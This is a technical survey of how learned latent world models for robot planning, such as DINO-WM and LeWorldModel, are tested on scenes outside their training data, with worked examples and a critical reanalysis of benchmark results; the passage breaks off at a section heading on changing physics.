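# Evaluating learned world models outside their training distribution

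## How a latent world model predicts and plans

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes when an agent acts in it. For example, from many recordings of a robot arm pushing a block, a model can learn to predict what would follow from actions that nobody has tried yet. Control engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1960s and 1970s, but those models were mostly equations or hand-built simulators (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). The newer models are neural networks that learn the dynamics from raw data, often video.

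A latent world model predicts in a compressed internal code, the latent state, rather than in pixels. This takes little enough compute that a planner, a search procedure, can try thousands of action sequences inside the model before the agent moves. The planner needs no separately trained policy for each task, only a way to score outcomes, and an image of the desired result is usually enough. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) switched tasks without retraining the model by flipping the sign of the score, so that the agent avoided a state it would otherwise have sought.

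This approach is attractive because it might also work in situations absent from the recordings, such as a block of another shape or a room with the door moved. Testing whether it does is hard because choosing an action from a camera image involves two networks, a distance formula and a search, and a failed attempt looks much the same whichever of them caused it.

### From image to prediction

The encoder takes an observation o_t, usually one camera image at time t, and returns the latent state z_t:

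z_t = enc(o_t)

Latent states vary a lot in size. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 192 numbers. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) keeps 384 numbers for each patch in a 14 × 14 grid, or about 75,000 numbers per image.

The predictor takes a latent state and an action a_t and returns an estimate of the next latent state. The hat marks a prediction:

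ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

The predictor often receives two or three past states as well, because a single image does not show velocity. Neighbouring video frames look nearly identical, so most of these models skip frames. One predictor step then covers five simulator steps, and a_t combines five small actions.

Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the actual next image, ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖², and uses no rewards or task labels. If the encoder is trained at the same time with no other penalty, it can map every image to the same point. Predictions are then perfect but useless, because the latent states no longer distinguish one image from another. Researchers avoid this problem, called collapse, either by freezing a pretrained encoder or by adding a penalty that keeps the latent states spread out.

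To look further ahead, the model feeds each prediction back in as the next input. This chain is a rollout, and errors travel along it. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, prove a ceiling for the simple case where the predictor sees one state at a time. Let δ be the largest error of a single step from a true state, and let Λ be the most by which the predictor can magnify a difference between two input states. After H steps the error is at most

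δ (Λ^H − 1) / (Λ − 1)

With δ = 0.1 and Λ = 1.5, the error after six steps can reach about 2.1. With Λ = 1 the formula reduces to Hδ, which is 0.6 here, and with Λ below 1 the bound levels off as the rollout gets longer. Terver and colleagues expect ordinary transformer predictors to have a Λ well above 1. The formula gives a worst case, and the error in a real rollout may be much smaller.

### Scoring a plan and searching for a better one

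The planner encodes the goal image o_g with the same encoder, z_g = enc(o_g). It then scores an action sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted state and the encoded goal:

C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

This is the goal cost, and lower is better. In one variant, Sobal and colleagues sum the distance to the goal over every step of the rollout, which favors reaching it early. Some planners also add a term for proprioception, the agent's own readings of its position, weighted at 0.1 relative to the image term.

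The usual way to find a cheap action sequence is the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw a batch of random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Roll each one out in the model and compute its goal cost.
3. Keep the few cheapest, called the elites.
4. Move the centre of the distribution to the elites' average, set its width to their spread, and draw again.

After a fixed number of rounds, the planner takes the centre of the last distribution as its plan. CEM needs no gradients, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, and it performs worse as the number of action values grows. Other planners follow the gradient of the cost through the predictor. Terver and colleagues found that these got stuck in poor solutions on flat navigation tasks where the agent must move away from the goal before reaching it.

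Model predictive control (MPC) repeats the search as the agent acts. The agent executes all or part of the plan, encodes a new image of the real environment and plans again. Each new plan starts from a real observation, which removes the error that built up in the previous rollout.

### One planning step by hand

In a made-up example, a robot arm's latent state has only two numbers, the position of its hand along a rail and the opening of its gripper. The numbers in a real encoder's latent state don't have such clear meanings. Each action also has two numbers, a move and a grip command. The predictor adds the whole move to the position and half the grip command to the opening. The arm starts at (0, 0), the goal image encodes to (3, 1), and the planner samples three candidate sequences of two actions each.

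| Candidate | Actions (move, grip) | After step 1 | After step 2 | Goal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0), then (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1² + 1² = 2 |
| B | (2, 0), then (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 0.5) | 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 |
| C | (0, 2), then (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2² + 0² = 4 |

B ranks first, A second and C last. C sets the gripper exactly right, but its hand stops two units short, and squaring the errors gives large misses disproportionate weight.

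Suppose the planner keeps two elites, A and B. Their average is the sequence (1.5, 0), then (1, 0.5), which ends at (2.5, 0.25) and has a cost of about 0.81. This is worse than B alone. The same gap exists in real planners. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the lowest-cost single candidate from the final average, which the official planner for the block-pushing task PushT executes instead.

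The spread among the elites also determines how much the next round varies each number. A and B share a second move, 1, and a first grip command, 0, so the next round will not vary either one. Real planners keep ten or thirty elites, which slows this narrowing but does not prevent it, and the narrowing can exclude a good plan early.

### The same search at full size

The official PushT planner, which Jia and colleagues ran with DINO-WM, draws 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, so it scores 9,000 candidates to produce one plan. It keeps the 10 best-scoring candidates (the elites) and puts the previous round's average back into the pool. A plan has six predictor steps of five simulator steps each, and a PushT action has two numbers. The search therefore runs over 60 numbers and needs 54,000 single-step predictions.

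Other groups set these values differently. For LeWorldModel, Maes and colleagues keep 30 elites, plan five predictor steps ahead, and run 30 rounds on PushT and 10 elsewhere. Computing time is one reason to limit the search. Zhou and colleagues found that a far smaller search, with 100 candidates and 10 rounds, took 53 seconds on one graphics card. LeWorldModel plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, largely because its latent state is much smaller.

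How often planners replan also varies. On PushT, the official planner executes all 30 planned simulator steps without taking a new observation. On Metaworld's robot-arm tasks, Terver and colleagues plan six predictor steps, execute three, and replan until the episode ends at 100 simulator steps.

### The models

Most of the evidence concerns six models, which differ mainly in where the latent space comes from.

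DINO-WM takes its latent space from DINOv2, an image network pretrained on a large collection of pictures, which it uses as a frozen encoder. Only the predictor is trained, to predict the patch features of the next frame. JEPA-WM works similarly, with a frozen encoder of the DINO family, but it also trains the predictor on short rollouts and feeds the action into every layer. Terver and colleagues use the name JEPA-WM for all models that learn dynamics only by predicting embeddings (JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture), including DINO-WM and PLDM. Jia and colleagues use it for the particular model that Terver's group released.

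PLDM, from Sobal and colleagues, trains its encoder and predictor together on whole rollouts of latent states. Penalties prevent collapse by keeping the latent values varied and uncorrelated. Another penalty requires that a small network can recover the action from two successive latent states, which makes the encoder less likely to drop information about what the action changed.

LeWorldModel (LeWM) also learns both parts together from pixels, but with only two penalties. The first is the next-state prediction error. The second pushes the latent states towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution by projecting them onto 1,024 random directions and testing each projection for normality. The model has about 15 million parameters.

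DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 come from reinforcement learning and normally need rewards. DreamerV3 keeps a recurrent state, a running memory of what it has observed, which it learns by reconstructing images and predicting rewards. It then trains a policy on imagined rollouts instead of planning at test time. TD-MPC2 learns latent dynamics without reconstruction, along with predictions of reward and long-run value, and a learned policy gives its planner a starting point. Neither was built to reach a goal image, so a comparison on goal-reaching tasks tests them outside their intended use.

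### The tasks

All six recurring tasks run in simulation.

- PushT: a round pusher moves a T-shaped block on a flat surface, and in the usual version both pusher and block must end at their target positions.
- TwoRoom: a dot has to cross from one room to another through a single door.
- Wall: nearly the same puzzle, which Zhou and colleagues built separately, with training data from random movement, where LeWorldModel's TwoRoom data come from a simple controller that heads for the door.
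- Reacher: a two-joint arm in a plane has to match a target pose with the whole arm, not only its tip.
- Cube: a simulated robot arm picks up a cube and puts it down at a target location, in three dimensions.
- Metaworld: a large set of robot-arm jobs such as opening a door, pressing a button or reaching around a wall.

### Where a failure can start

Suppose the recordings of the invented arm contain moves of up to 1.5, and that on the real arm a command of 2 stalls the motor. The predictor has learned to add moves together, and it still does so for a command of 2. Candidate B, which ranked first, would really end at (1, 0.5) at a cost of 4.25, making it the worst of the three. The predictor is at fault here. The 0.25 is B's predicted-outcome cost, and the 4.25 is its real-outcome cost, which uses the encoding of what actually happened. A gap between these two costs that changes the ranking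 of the candidates points to an error in the predictor.

The search can fail even when the networks work. The sequence (1.5, 1), then (1.5, 1), reaches the goal exactly, both in the model and on the real arm, at a cost of 0. But it was not among the three candidates, and no later round could produce it once A and B had fixed the second move at 1.

The encoder can lose information before any prediction starts. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes versions of LeWorldModel in a scene with two balls, one controlled by the agent and one belonging to the environment. The penalty prevented collapse, but the latent state followed only the environment's ball, and planning suffered.

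Terver and colleagues report that success is "very sensitive" to the planner's settings with the world model held fixed. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that a planner may score the state at the end of its plan but execute only the first part, so the agent never reaches the scored state by following that plan.

The goal cost is hard to assign to one component because its formula belongs to the planner, but what the formula measures depends on the encoder. Anyone can replace the formula without retraining. If the invented encoder is changed so that its number for the gripper opening is five times larger, no information is lost and the predictor can be as accurate as before, but the costs of A, B and C become 26, 6.25 and 4. C now has the lowest cost, although its perfectly set gripper is two units from where it should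 be. The problem can be attributed to the encoder, which stretched one number, or to the formula, which weights every number equally. Fixing either would restore the old ranking.

Real models have the same problem. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the predictions on Cube with encodings of what really happened. The goal cost still barely distinguished the candidates that had left the cube near its target from those that had not, so a better predictor would not have fixed the ranking. The fault lies in the encoder, the distance formula, or how they fit together, but this test cannot show which.

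## What generalising to unseen scenarios means for a dynamics model

The invented arm's predictor went wrong at a command of 2 because its recordings contained no move larger than 1.5. A situation can also be new because a block has a different colour or weight, a familiar action comes at an unfamiliar moment, the goal is farther away, or the planner's search reaches states that are not in the recordings. "Out of distribution" means little unless we specify which of these has changed, because each can disrupt a different part of the system.

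### Five kinds of novelty

The appearance of a scene can change while its physics stays the same. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on PushT with a light grey block and then tested it with a red one. The red block moves exactly as the grey one did, so any drop in planning performance starts in the encoder.

Geometry and physics can change too. The same group trained on blocks shaped like a T, an L, a Z and a plus sign, and tested on an I, a square and a smaller T. The laws of contact stay the same, but a push at the same spot turns the new block differently. In PointMaze, where forces steer a small agent through a maze, they cut the agent's mass to a fifth. The same force then accelerates it five times as much, so even a predictor that had learned the training physics perfectly would give wrong answers.

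Third, an unseen scenario may be a new combination of familiar elements. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this case. In the PushT recordings, a pusher that is far from the block nearly always heads towards it. In the paper's variant, Avoid-T, the pusher has to reach a corner without touching the block. The recordings contain the positions and movements this requires, but seldom together.

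The goal can also lie farther away than the model was built to predict. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tests a planner that plans five control steps ahead on 16 Metaworld tasks, using the real simulator in place of the learned model. Success fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. The simulator predicts perfectly, so unfamiliar dynamics cannot be the cause. The drop came from scoring a short rollout by its distance to a faraway target, since a good plan may first have to move away from the goal, for instance to position the gripper before a grasp.

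The last kind, planner-induced shift, occurs when the planner's search leads the model to action sequences and latent states that the training data rarely or never contained. It can occur even when the start, the goal and the environment all match that data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a mismatch between training and planning. The model is trained to predict the next state along recorded trajectories, but the planner uses it to optimise whole sequences of actions, and the goal cost has no term that keeps those sequences close to the recordings. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the same point formally, and adds that not every optimised plan leaves the training distribution.

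The search also selects for the model's mistakes. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) explain in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* that some candidates score well because they lead to the goal, and others only because the model's forecast for them is too optimistic. A model that misjudges one candidate in 300 can have excellent average accuracy, but if the mistake gives that candidate the best score, the planner picks it.

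Agrawal and colleagues measure how much worse a plan turns out than predicted by subtracting the cost of its predicted outcome from the cost of its real outcome. They found a large gap mainly in gradient-based planners, and Tian and colleagues later found one with CEM as well. Limiting each action to its recorded range does not fully solve the problem, because actions within that range can still form a sequence that the model mispredicts. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, use a separate network to keep the whole proposed trajectory close to the training data.

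### Marginal support, joint support and the product space

Nam and colleagues give exact definitions that separate a new combination from a new ingredient. They describe the environment by its physical factors z_1, …, z_K, such as the pusher's position and the block's angle, together with the action a. The support of a quantity is the set of values it takes in the data.

- The marginal support of one factor contains every value that this factor takes at any moment of any training trajectory. Actions have a marginal support of their own.
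- The joint training support contains every complete combination (z_1, …, z_K, a) that occurs in training.
- The product space contains every combination that one could assemble from the marginal supports, whether or not it ever occurred.

The joint support always lies inside the product space and usually covers only a small part of it. If three state factors and the action can each take ten values, the product space holds 10,000 combinations. An expert that always chooses the same action in the same state covers at most 1,000 of them, however long it runs.

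Recombination means predicting for a point inside the product of the marginal supports but outside the joint support. Extrapolation in the stricter sense means predicting for a point outside at least one variable's marginal support. On the invented arm, predicting the effect of a command of 2 requires extrapolation. If the recordings contained moves of 1.5 only with the gripper closed, predicting the same move with the gripper open would require recombination.

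Only properties that vary during training count as factors. If every training block is grey, colour is not a factor, and a red block lies outside the scheme. Whether a scenario counts as a recombination also depends on how one divides the state into factors. Suppose the pusher moved only along the left and bottom edges of the table during training. If its horizontal and vertical coordinates are separate factors, each has covered its full range, and the middle of the table counts as a recombination. If position is one factor, the middle is a value not seen in training. Nam and colleagues treat a two-dimensional position as one factor, which is the stricter choice.

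Measured positions almost never repeat exactly, so in practice support has to be estimated. A factor counts as familiar only if at least 95% of its test values fall where the estimated training density is no lower than its own first percentile. Two further checks compare the test values with the range and overall spread of the training data. For complete combinations of factors, Nam and colleagues report the share of test points whose estimated density is above a threshold set in the same way. A low share means the combinations are new or rare.

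Rare and absent combinations of state and action need different fixes. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that generate video. It weights each recorded action by how often a target policy would choose it, divided by how often the recorded policy did. If the recorded policy chose an action 1% of the time and the target policy always chooses it, each example of that action gets a weight of 100. If the recorded policy never chose it, there is nothing to reweight, and only new data can help. The paper also bounds the loss from following the planner instead of taking the best action. The main term is the model's error on the training distribution multiplied by a measure of how much the planner's choices differ from the best ones, relative to the recorded policy. A small training error therefore doesn't guarantee a small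 loss when the planner favours actions that are rare in the recordings.

The encoder's task may be harder than the predictor's, because the encoder receives an image of the factors, and familiar factors can combine into an image unlike any in the recordings. For example, an arm may cover a cube from a side where the arm never stood before. TwoRoom is an exception because only the dot moves, so a familiar position always gives a familiar image.

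### A perfect predictor that ignores the action

A model can fit expert recordings without error and still contain no information about what actions do. Nam and colleagues prove this for a deterministic world in which the model receives the true state. The true dynamics are z′ = T(z, a), and the expert always takes the action a = π(z).

1. Every recorded transition starts in some state z, uses the action π(z) and ends in T(z, π(z)).
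2. Define a predictor D(z, a) = T(z, π(z)). It accepts an action as input and never uses it.
3. On every recorded transition a equals π(z), so D returns the recorded next state. Its error is zero, and it stays zero on new recordings of the same expert.
4. Now assume that actions matter, meaning that in some states two actions from the recordings, a and b, lead to different next states: T(z, a) ≠ T(z, b).
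5. A predictor that ignores the action returns one answer, h(z), for both. If it were right both times, T(z, a) = h(z) = T(z, b), which contradicts step 4. It must therefore be wrong on at least one combination in the product space.

In a simple world, the state is one number z that follows the rule z′ = z + a, and the expert in the recordings always plays a = +1. A model that always predicts z + 1 fits every recording. From z = 3 with a = −1, the true next state is 2 but the model predicts 4, an error of 2.

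By the definitions above, though, this example requires extrapolation, because the action −1 never occurs in the recordings. It becomes a case of recombination if the expert instead heads for a goal at 0, playing +1 from every negative position and −1 from every positive one, so that both actions occur. The predictor that returns z + 1 for negative z and z − 1 for positive z still has no error on the recordings. From z = −3 with a = −1, it predicts −2 where the truth is −4. It is again off by 2, even though the position and the action each appear in the recordings. A planner could not use such a model to choose between actions, because it would predict the same outcome for every candidate starting from the same state.

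The proof shows that expert recordings cannot rule out such a predictor. It does not show that training will produce one, because z + a fits the same recordings equally well and is simpler. However, larger models do show the fault. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model with 350 million parameters on 200 control tasks, and list "action-marginalized" predictions among its three kinds of failure. They test for these by shuffling the actions among the examples in a batch. If the prediction error barely rises, the model was not using the actions. They attribute all three kinds of failure to gaps in the coverage of states and actions.

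Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, argue that a model trained on near-expert data can "rationally ignore" the action. They score how much a model gains from using the action by subtracting its prediction error with the action from its error without it. They prove that this score cannot exceed the conditional mutual information between action and next state, which is how much information the action adds about the next state once the current state is known. This bound is zero for both experts in the one-number world, because the state already determines the action. It would be about 0.47 bits if the expert played the opposite action one time in ten, and 1 bit if the expert tossed a coin each time.

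The ceiling applies to the mix of states and actions used to compute the score. It carries over to other situations only if the model has no built-in structure that lets it extrapolate, as Bateman and colleagues state. Their experiments still suggest that varied training data helps more than a larger volume of it. In a simulated manipulation task, they trained a model on 3,000 expert demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected to show varied effects of actions. It followed commands for the robot's hand as faithfully as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

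### When recombination needs no extrapolation

A model may not need training data that covers the whole product space, which is infeasible for most robots. Nam and colleagues give a sufficient condition under which a model can handle new combinations without extrapolating. They divide the dynamics into regimes, such as free motion, contact and grasping, and assume that within a regime the next value of each factor k depends on only a few inputs, called its local inputs, u_k. The condition is met if, for every factor k, each value of u_k in the test also occurred in training in the same regime. The complete combination may then be new, but each individual rule receives only inputs that occurred in training.

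In PushT, as long as the pusher moves freely, its next position depends only on its current position and the action, and the block's next position depends only on the block's current position. With ten values each for pusher position, block position and action, there are 1,000 combinations. But the pusher's rule has only 100 possible inputs and the block's rule has 10, so 100 well-chosen transitions cover every input to both rules. If the learned rule for each factor k (here, the pusher or the block) is off by at most ε_k on its training inputs, the error on any new combination of those inputs is at most the square root of Σ ε_k². For example, if the rules are off by at most 0.03 and 0.04, the total error is at most 0.05.

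The condition assumes that training has found the right rules and that the model can tell which regime it is in. Nam and colleagues present it as an illustration and do not claim that expert recordings alone would meet it. The goal-seeking expert's recordings don't meet it, because the next position in the one-number world depends on both z and a, which makes the pair (−3, −1) an unseen local input.

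More structure would help, such as assuming the model has the form f(z) + g(a), so that an action adds the same amount everywhere. The goal-seeking expert's recordings still don't determine the model, because f can account for the actions' whole effect while g stays at zero. But if the expert deviated from its habit just once, so that both actions occurred at one position, g(+1) − g(−1) would have to be 2, and every other recombination would follow from that.

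Contact between objects undermines both kinds of structure. Suppose a block sits at b, to the right of the pusher on the same line, and the pusher can shove it, so that b′ = max(b, z + a). Without contact the block stays at b, and with contact it ends at z + a. Each rule is simple, but which one applies depends on b, z and a together. The action also no longer adds a fixed amount to the block's position, since a step of 1 moves the block only if the pusher starts close enough to it.

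On a real table, the contact rule also has more inputs. How far a T-shaped block slides and turns depends on where the pusher presses, the block's angle and the direction of the push. Covering these local inputs means covering most of the joint space, which the condition was supposed to avoid. Familiar input values can even combine into a new kind of contact, as when a gripper holds a cube by opposite edges after the model was trained only on grasps of opposite faces. Nam and colleagues' tests fit this account, since predictors given the true state kept their planning success in free-motion variants but did much worse in most contact-rich ones.

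### How much to ask of a model

Researchers disagree about which of these demands is fair. Nam and colleagues hold that a reusable dynamics model should recombine what it has seen. They write that tests with unseen factors are valuable for robustness but "may go beyond the generalization expected from a reusable dynamics model". Maes and colleagues designed the *stable-worldmodel* platform around a broader demand. They argue that success near the training distribution cannot show whether a model has learned reusable dynamics or correlations that happen to work there, so a test should also change colours, shapes, sizes and physical parameters. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) tests just as broadly, with seven kinds of image corruption alongside changes of colour, geometry, mass and damping. The dispute is partly one of emphasis, as Quentin Le Lidec and Randall Balestriero co-wrote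 both *AnyGoal* and *stable-worldmodel*.

The main question is whether the training data could have taught the model the right answer. In PushT, the movable T is grey and the fixed target T is green. Wang and colleagues suspect that their model tells the two apart by colour, because updating it during the test helped only modestly after they painted either one red. On the broader view, a test should expose reliance on accidental cues like this. On the narrower view, colour always distinguished the two Ts in training, and the recordings gave the model no reason to rely on shape instead.

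The narrower view is sound for diagnosis, because a failure on a red block is mostly evidence about the encoder and only weak evidence about whether the predictor learned what actions do. It is less convincing as a standard for what a model should be able to do. The example of the goal-seeking expert shows that recordings alone don't determine what happens in recombinations either. Predicting those correctly requires assuming that an action has much the same effect in different places, just as handling the red block requires assuming that paint doesn't affect motion. Most people would find the assumption about paint at least as natural, and pretraining on a large collection of pictures exposes an encoder to many red objects. The broader tests are the relevant ones for someone about to put a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

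A changed mass is different, because one image may not contain enough information to predict the motion. Maes and colleagues leave mass, density, gravity and friction out of their picture of perturbed scenes for this reason. Suppose two agents look identical, and the same push gives one a speed of 1 and the other, with a fifth of the mass, a speed of 5. A predictor that receives only a single frame and the push must predict the same speed for both. Its best prediction is 3, which is off by 2 each time, and no amount of training data or computing power would reduce that error.

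Earlier frames and actions can supply the missing information, since the agent's response to one push shows how it will respond to the next. Wang and colleagues found that their model performed well with the lighter agent in PointMaze before any updating. They suggest that it may have used its history of three frames, but did not test this explanation. Training used a single mass, so learning to estimate mass from motion would not have improved the model's predictions. The model may instead have inferred the agent's higher speed from successive frames and extrapolated from it, and replanning after every chunk of actions would have corrected some of the remaining error. A stronger test of whether a model can identify hidden physics would train it on several masses, then show it a few pushes of an agent with an unfamiliar mass before scoring its predictions.

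## Changing appearance, shape and physics while keeping the task

The easiest way to test a model on something new is to keep the task and change the scene. For example, a block still has to reach its target, but it is now red, bigger or heavier on one side. Researchers who trained policies from pixels did this first, mostly by changing appearance. The Natural RL Environment (2018) put natural images behind the agent. The Distracting Control Suite (2021) added varying backgrounds, colours and camera positions to the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies to control. Maes and colleagues argue that these benchmarks and their successors each cover one family of environments and change only what the camera sees. Their platform, stable-worldmodel, covers many families and can change more than the image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues presented a first version in *stable-worldmodel-v1*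 in February 2026, and a fuller one followed in May.

### How the platform edits a scene

The platform can edit the simulator. PushT offers 16 factors of variation, including the colour, size and shape of the pusher and the block. TwoRoom offers 17, including the number of doors and the thickness of the wall. The user picks a factor and either sets its value or lets the platform draw one at random. The value stays fixed throughout each episode, so a failure can't be caused by the factor changing between frames.

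The other method uses visual wrappers, which alter each frame after the simulator has drawn it by blurring it, adding noise, shifting it or covering part of it with a solid patch. The platform has eleven wrappers, and they work even on Atari games, whose internals a user cannot edit. But wrappers change only the image, so they can't be used to test whether a model handles different motion.

In the February version, PushT has no factors for gravity, friction or mass. Other tasks do, such as the walking robots, where a user can change the floor's friction, make a torso denser or lock a knee. The platform's PushT results therefore mostly cover changes in appearance and shape.

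The goal should also be reachable, because failing to reach an impossible goal doesn't show that the model is bad. Maes and colleagues usually take the start and the goal from one recorded trajectory. An episode starts from frame o_t, and the goal image is the frame 25 steps later, o_{t+25}. The goal is reachable because the recorded agent reached it in those 25 steps. The planner has 50 steps and executes its whole 25-step plan before observing again, so it can plan twice. An episode succeeds if the combined position error of the pusher and the block ends within 20 pixels and the block's angle is within about 20 degrees of the goal.

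This guarantee holds only in the recorded scene. If someone swaps the T for a square, the recorded pushes will move it somewhere else, and the old goal frame may show a position that no plan can reach in time. The safe procedure, which the platform allows, is to record new trajectories in the altered scene and take starts and goals from those.

### The baselines and the factor table

Maes and colleagues trained all their models on the same expert PushT recordings. LeWorldModel (LeWM) reached 94% of goals taken from expert trajectories, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% and TD-MPC2 12%. A policy that imitates the expert without planning reached 75%. The comparison used 50 start–goal pairs, so LeWM succeeded in one more episode than DINO-WM.

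Small leads like this one are unreliable. In *VIScore*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) got 96% for LeWM on PushT with the usual random seed, which determines the 50 goals, but an average of 91% with three fresh seeds.

TD-MPC2's 12% is due more to the offline setting than to the implementation. When Maes and colleagues let their implementation collect its own data on nine DeepMind Control tasks, it matched or beat a standard reinforcement learning method on most of them. They suspect that when TD-MPC2 learns only from recordings, it proposes actions unlike any in the data and the predictor misjudges them. A projection of its latent states supports this, showing that the states reached by its learned policy quickly drift away from the expert's.

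They then changed one property at a time. In the table below, "anchor" means the green T painted on the tabletop and "canvas" means the background. The goal is a later frame of a recording, so the green T does not mark the goal here.

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of anchor | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Colour of pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
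| Colour of block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Size of anchor | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Size of pusher | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of block | 12% | 14% | 8% |

Four more rows vary the anchor's angle, the pusher's angle, the anchor's position and the pusher's velocity, with values from 4% to 32%.

The first row has no changes to appearance, shape or physics, yet the three models that scored 94%, 78% and 92% now score 50.8%, 50.8% and 20.0%. This is because Maes and colleagues took the starts and goals for this table from the trajectories of a random policy, as they state in an appendix. The first row therefore already contains a shift. The scene looks exactly as it did in training, but the models have to reach situations that an expert would seldom have produced.

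### One change hidden behind another

The February version had already reported this effect for DINO-WM, which reached 94.0% of the goals taken from expert trajectories and 12.0% of those taken from random-policy trajectories, with no visual change. None of the colour, size or shape changes in the table can be shown to have lowered DINO-WM's success rate by nearly as much.

In February, though, Maes and colleagues gave 94.0% in the "None" row of the factor table. All thirteen altered scores are identical to those in May's DINO-WM column. Because scores such as 18% for a recoloured pusher were far below 94%, they concluded that the model had limited robustness to changes in its environment. Compared with May's baseline of 20.0%, however, recolouring the pusher appears to have almost no effect. If the altered scores come from random-policy goals, as the May caption states, then May's baseline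 is the right one, and February's comparison mixed a change of goals with a change of scene.

The DINO-WM column is therefore not evidence that a frozen, pretrained encoder either tolerates new colours or is fragile, because the model's score is so low before any alteration that it can hardly fall further. Its thirteen scores in altered scenes average 12.9%, close to the 12.0% reported in February for random-policy goals in an unaltered scene.

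Chance also accounts for much of the variation between rows. Maes and colleagues do not give the number of episodes per cell, but every altered score is an even whole number, as 50 episodes would produce. The 50.8% fits 130 successes out of 256, the number of trajectories they used per setting in a related analysis of prediction error. With 50 episodes, a score of 20% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%. If DINO-WM's true rate were 13% in every altered row, its scores would still scatter about as widely as they do, so its 4% for a resized pusher is not good evidence that size matters more than colour.

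LeWM and PLDM both average 18.6% success over the thirteen altered rows, down from 50.8%, a drop far too large for chance. The exception is PLDM with a differently shaped pusher, which scored 52%. Even allowing for noise, that is clearly above its other altered rows, while LeWM lost about half its success under the same change. The two models share an architecture and differ in their training penalties, so the architecture alone can't explain this difference. PLDM also fell to 8% when only the pusher's colour changed. Perhaps its encoder finds the pusher by colour and makes little use of its outline, but nobody has tested this.

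LeWM seems to depend on background colour. When Maes and colleagues swept the background through the colour wheel, success stayed high near white and towards green, the colour of the anchor, but collapsed towards red, blue and purple. They suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between foreground and background. It also tolerated a few distracting squares on the table, but success fell quickly as they added more.

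### The same changes with ordinary goals

To isolate the effect of changing a scene, a model must first score well on the unaltered one. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) used the same platform and changed one factor at a time, drawing on a fixed list of unseen values, such as a red, yellow or black pusher instead of a blue one. It compared LeWM and DINO-WM with an object-centric model, which describes a scene with a few separate vectors, ideally one per object. All models had the same planner and search budget.

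On PushT, LeWM collapsed when objects changed colour, while DINO-WM degraded only moderately and the object-centric model kept the highest success. A new background colour hurt every model, LeWM most. DINO-WM and the object-centric model both use frozen image features from the DINO family, which Nazirjonov and colleagues consider the main source of their robustness. The DINO-WM column above could not show this difference between models.

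On Cube, the two models with pretrained features succeeded about as often under every change as on the unaltered task. LeWM did fairly well with a new cube colour or size, but its success rate fell to about 48% with a different floor colour or a camera turned by five degrees. A random policy also scores 48% on Cube, because success depends only on where the cube ends up and many goals lie near the start. On PushT, a random policy scores 2%. PLDM's 62% on Cube in the May comparison is therefore much less impressive than it looks, and TD-MPC2's 4% is worse than random.

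Every model failed when an object's shape changed, including the two that handled new colours well. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute these failures to the changed contact dynamics, which good image features don't capture.

Wu and colleagues report what looks like the opposite. They trained LeWM only on the T and tested it on six other blocks: an L, a Z, a plus sign, an I, a small T and a square. It reached 79.1%. They also varied how many steps lay between start and goal, and the longer distances give a strange result:

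| Steps from start to goal | 25 | 50 | 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, training shape (three fresh seeds) | 91% | 44% | 21% |
| LeWM, six unseen shapes | 79.1% | 61.8% | 44.3% |
| Random policy, six unseen shapes | 10.1% | 7.3% | 3.0% |

At 75 steps, the model does twice as well on shapes it has never seen as on the one it trained on. The goals are probably easier, since unfamiliar blocks are unlikely to be easier to push. Wu and colleagues built each test by replaying the expert's original actions on the new block from a matching start. The expert had aimed those pushes at a T, so some of them miss another shape. The block then stays where it is, and the planner has little to do except move the pusher. Wu and colleagues noticed that some shapes stop moving early, so they included a random policy as a reference. LeWM scores far above the random policy, which suggests that the goals aren't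 trivial, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 79.1% involves pushing an unfamiliar shape.

LeWM's success rate with an unseen block shape is 79.1% on replayed expert actions and 12% on random-policy goals, while Nazirjonov and colleagues count the shape change as a failure for LeWM. It seems that LeWM can often handle a new shape when the task needs little precise contact. Settling this would require reporting success separately for goals in which the block moves a long way.

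### Changing the physics

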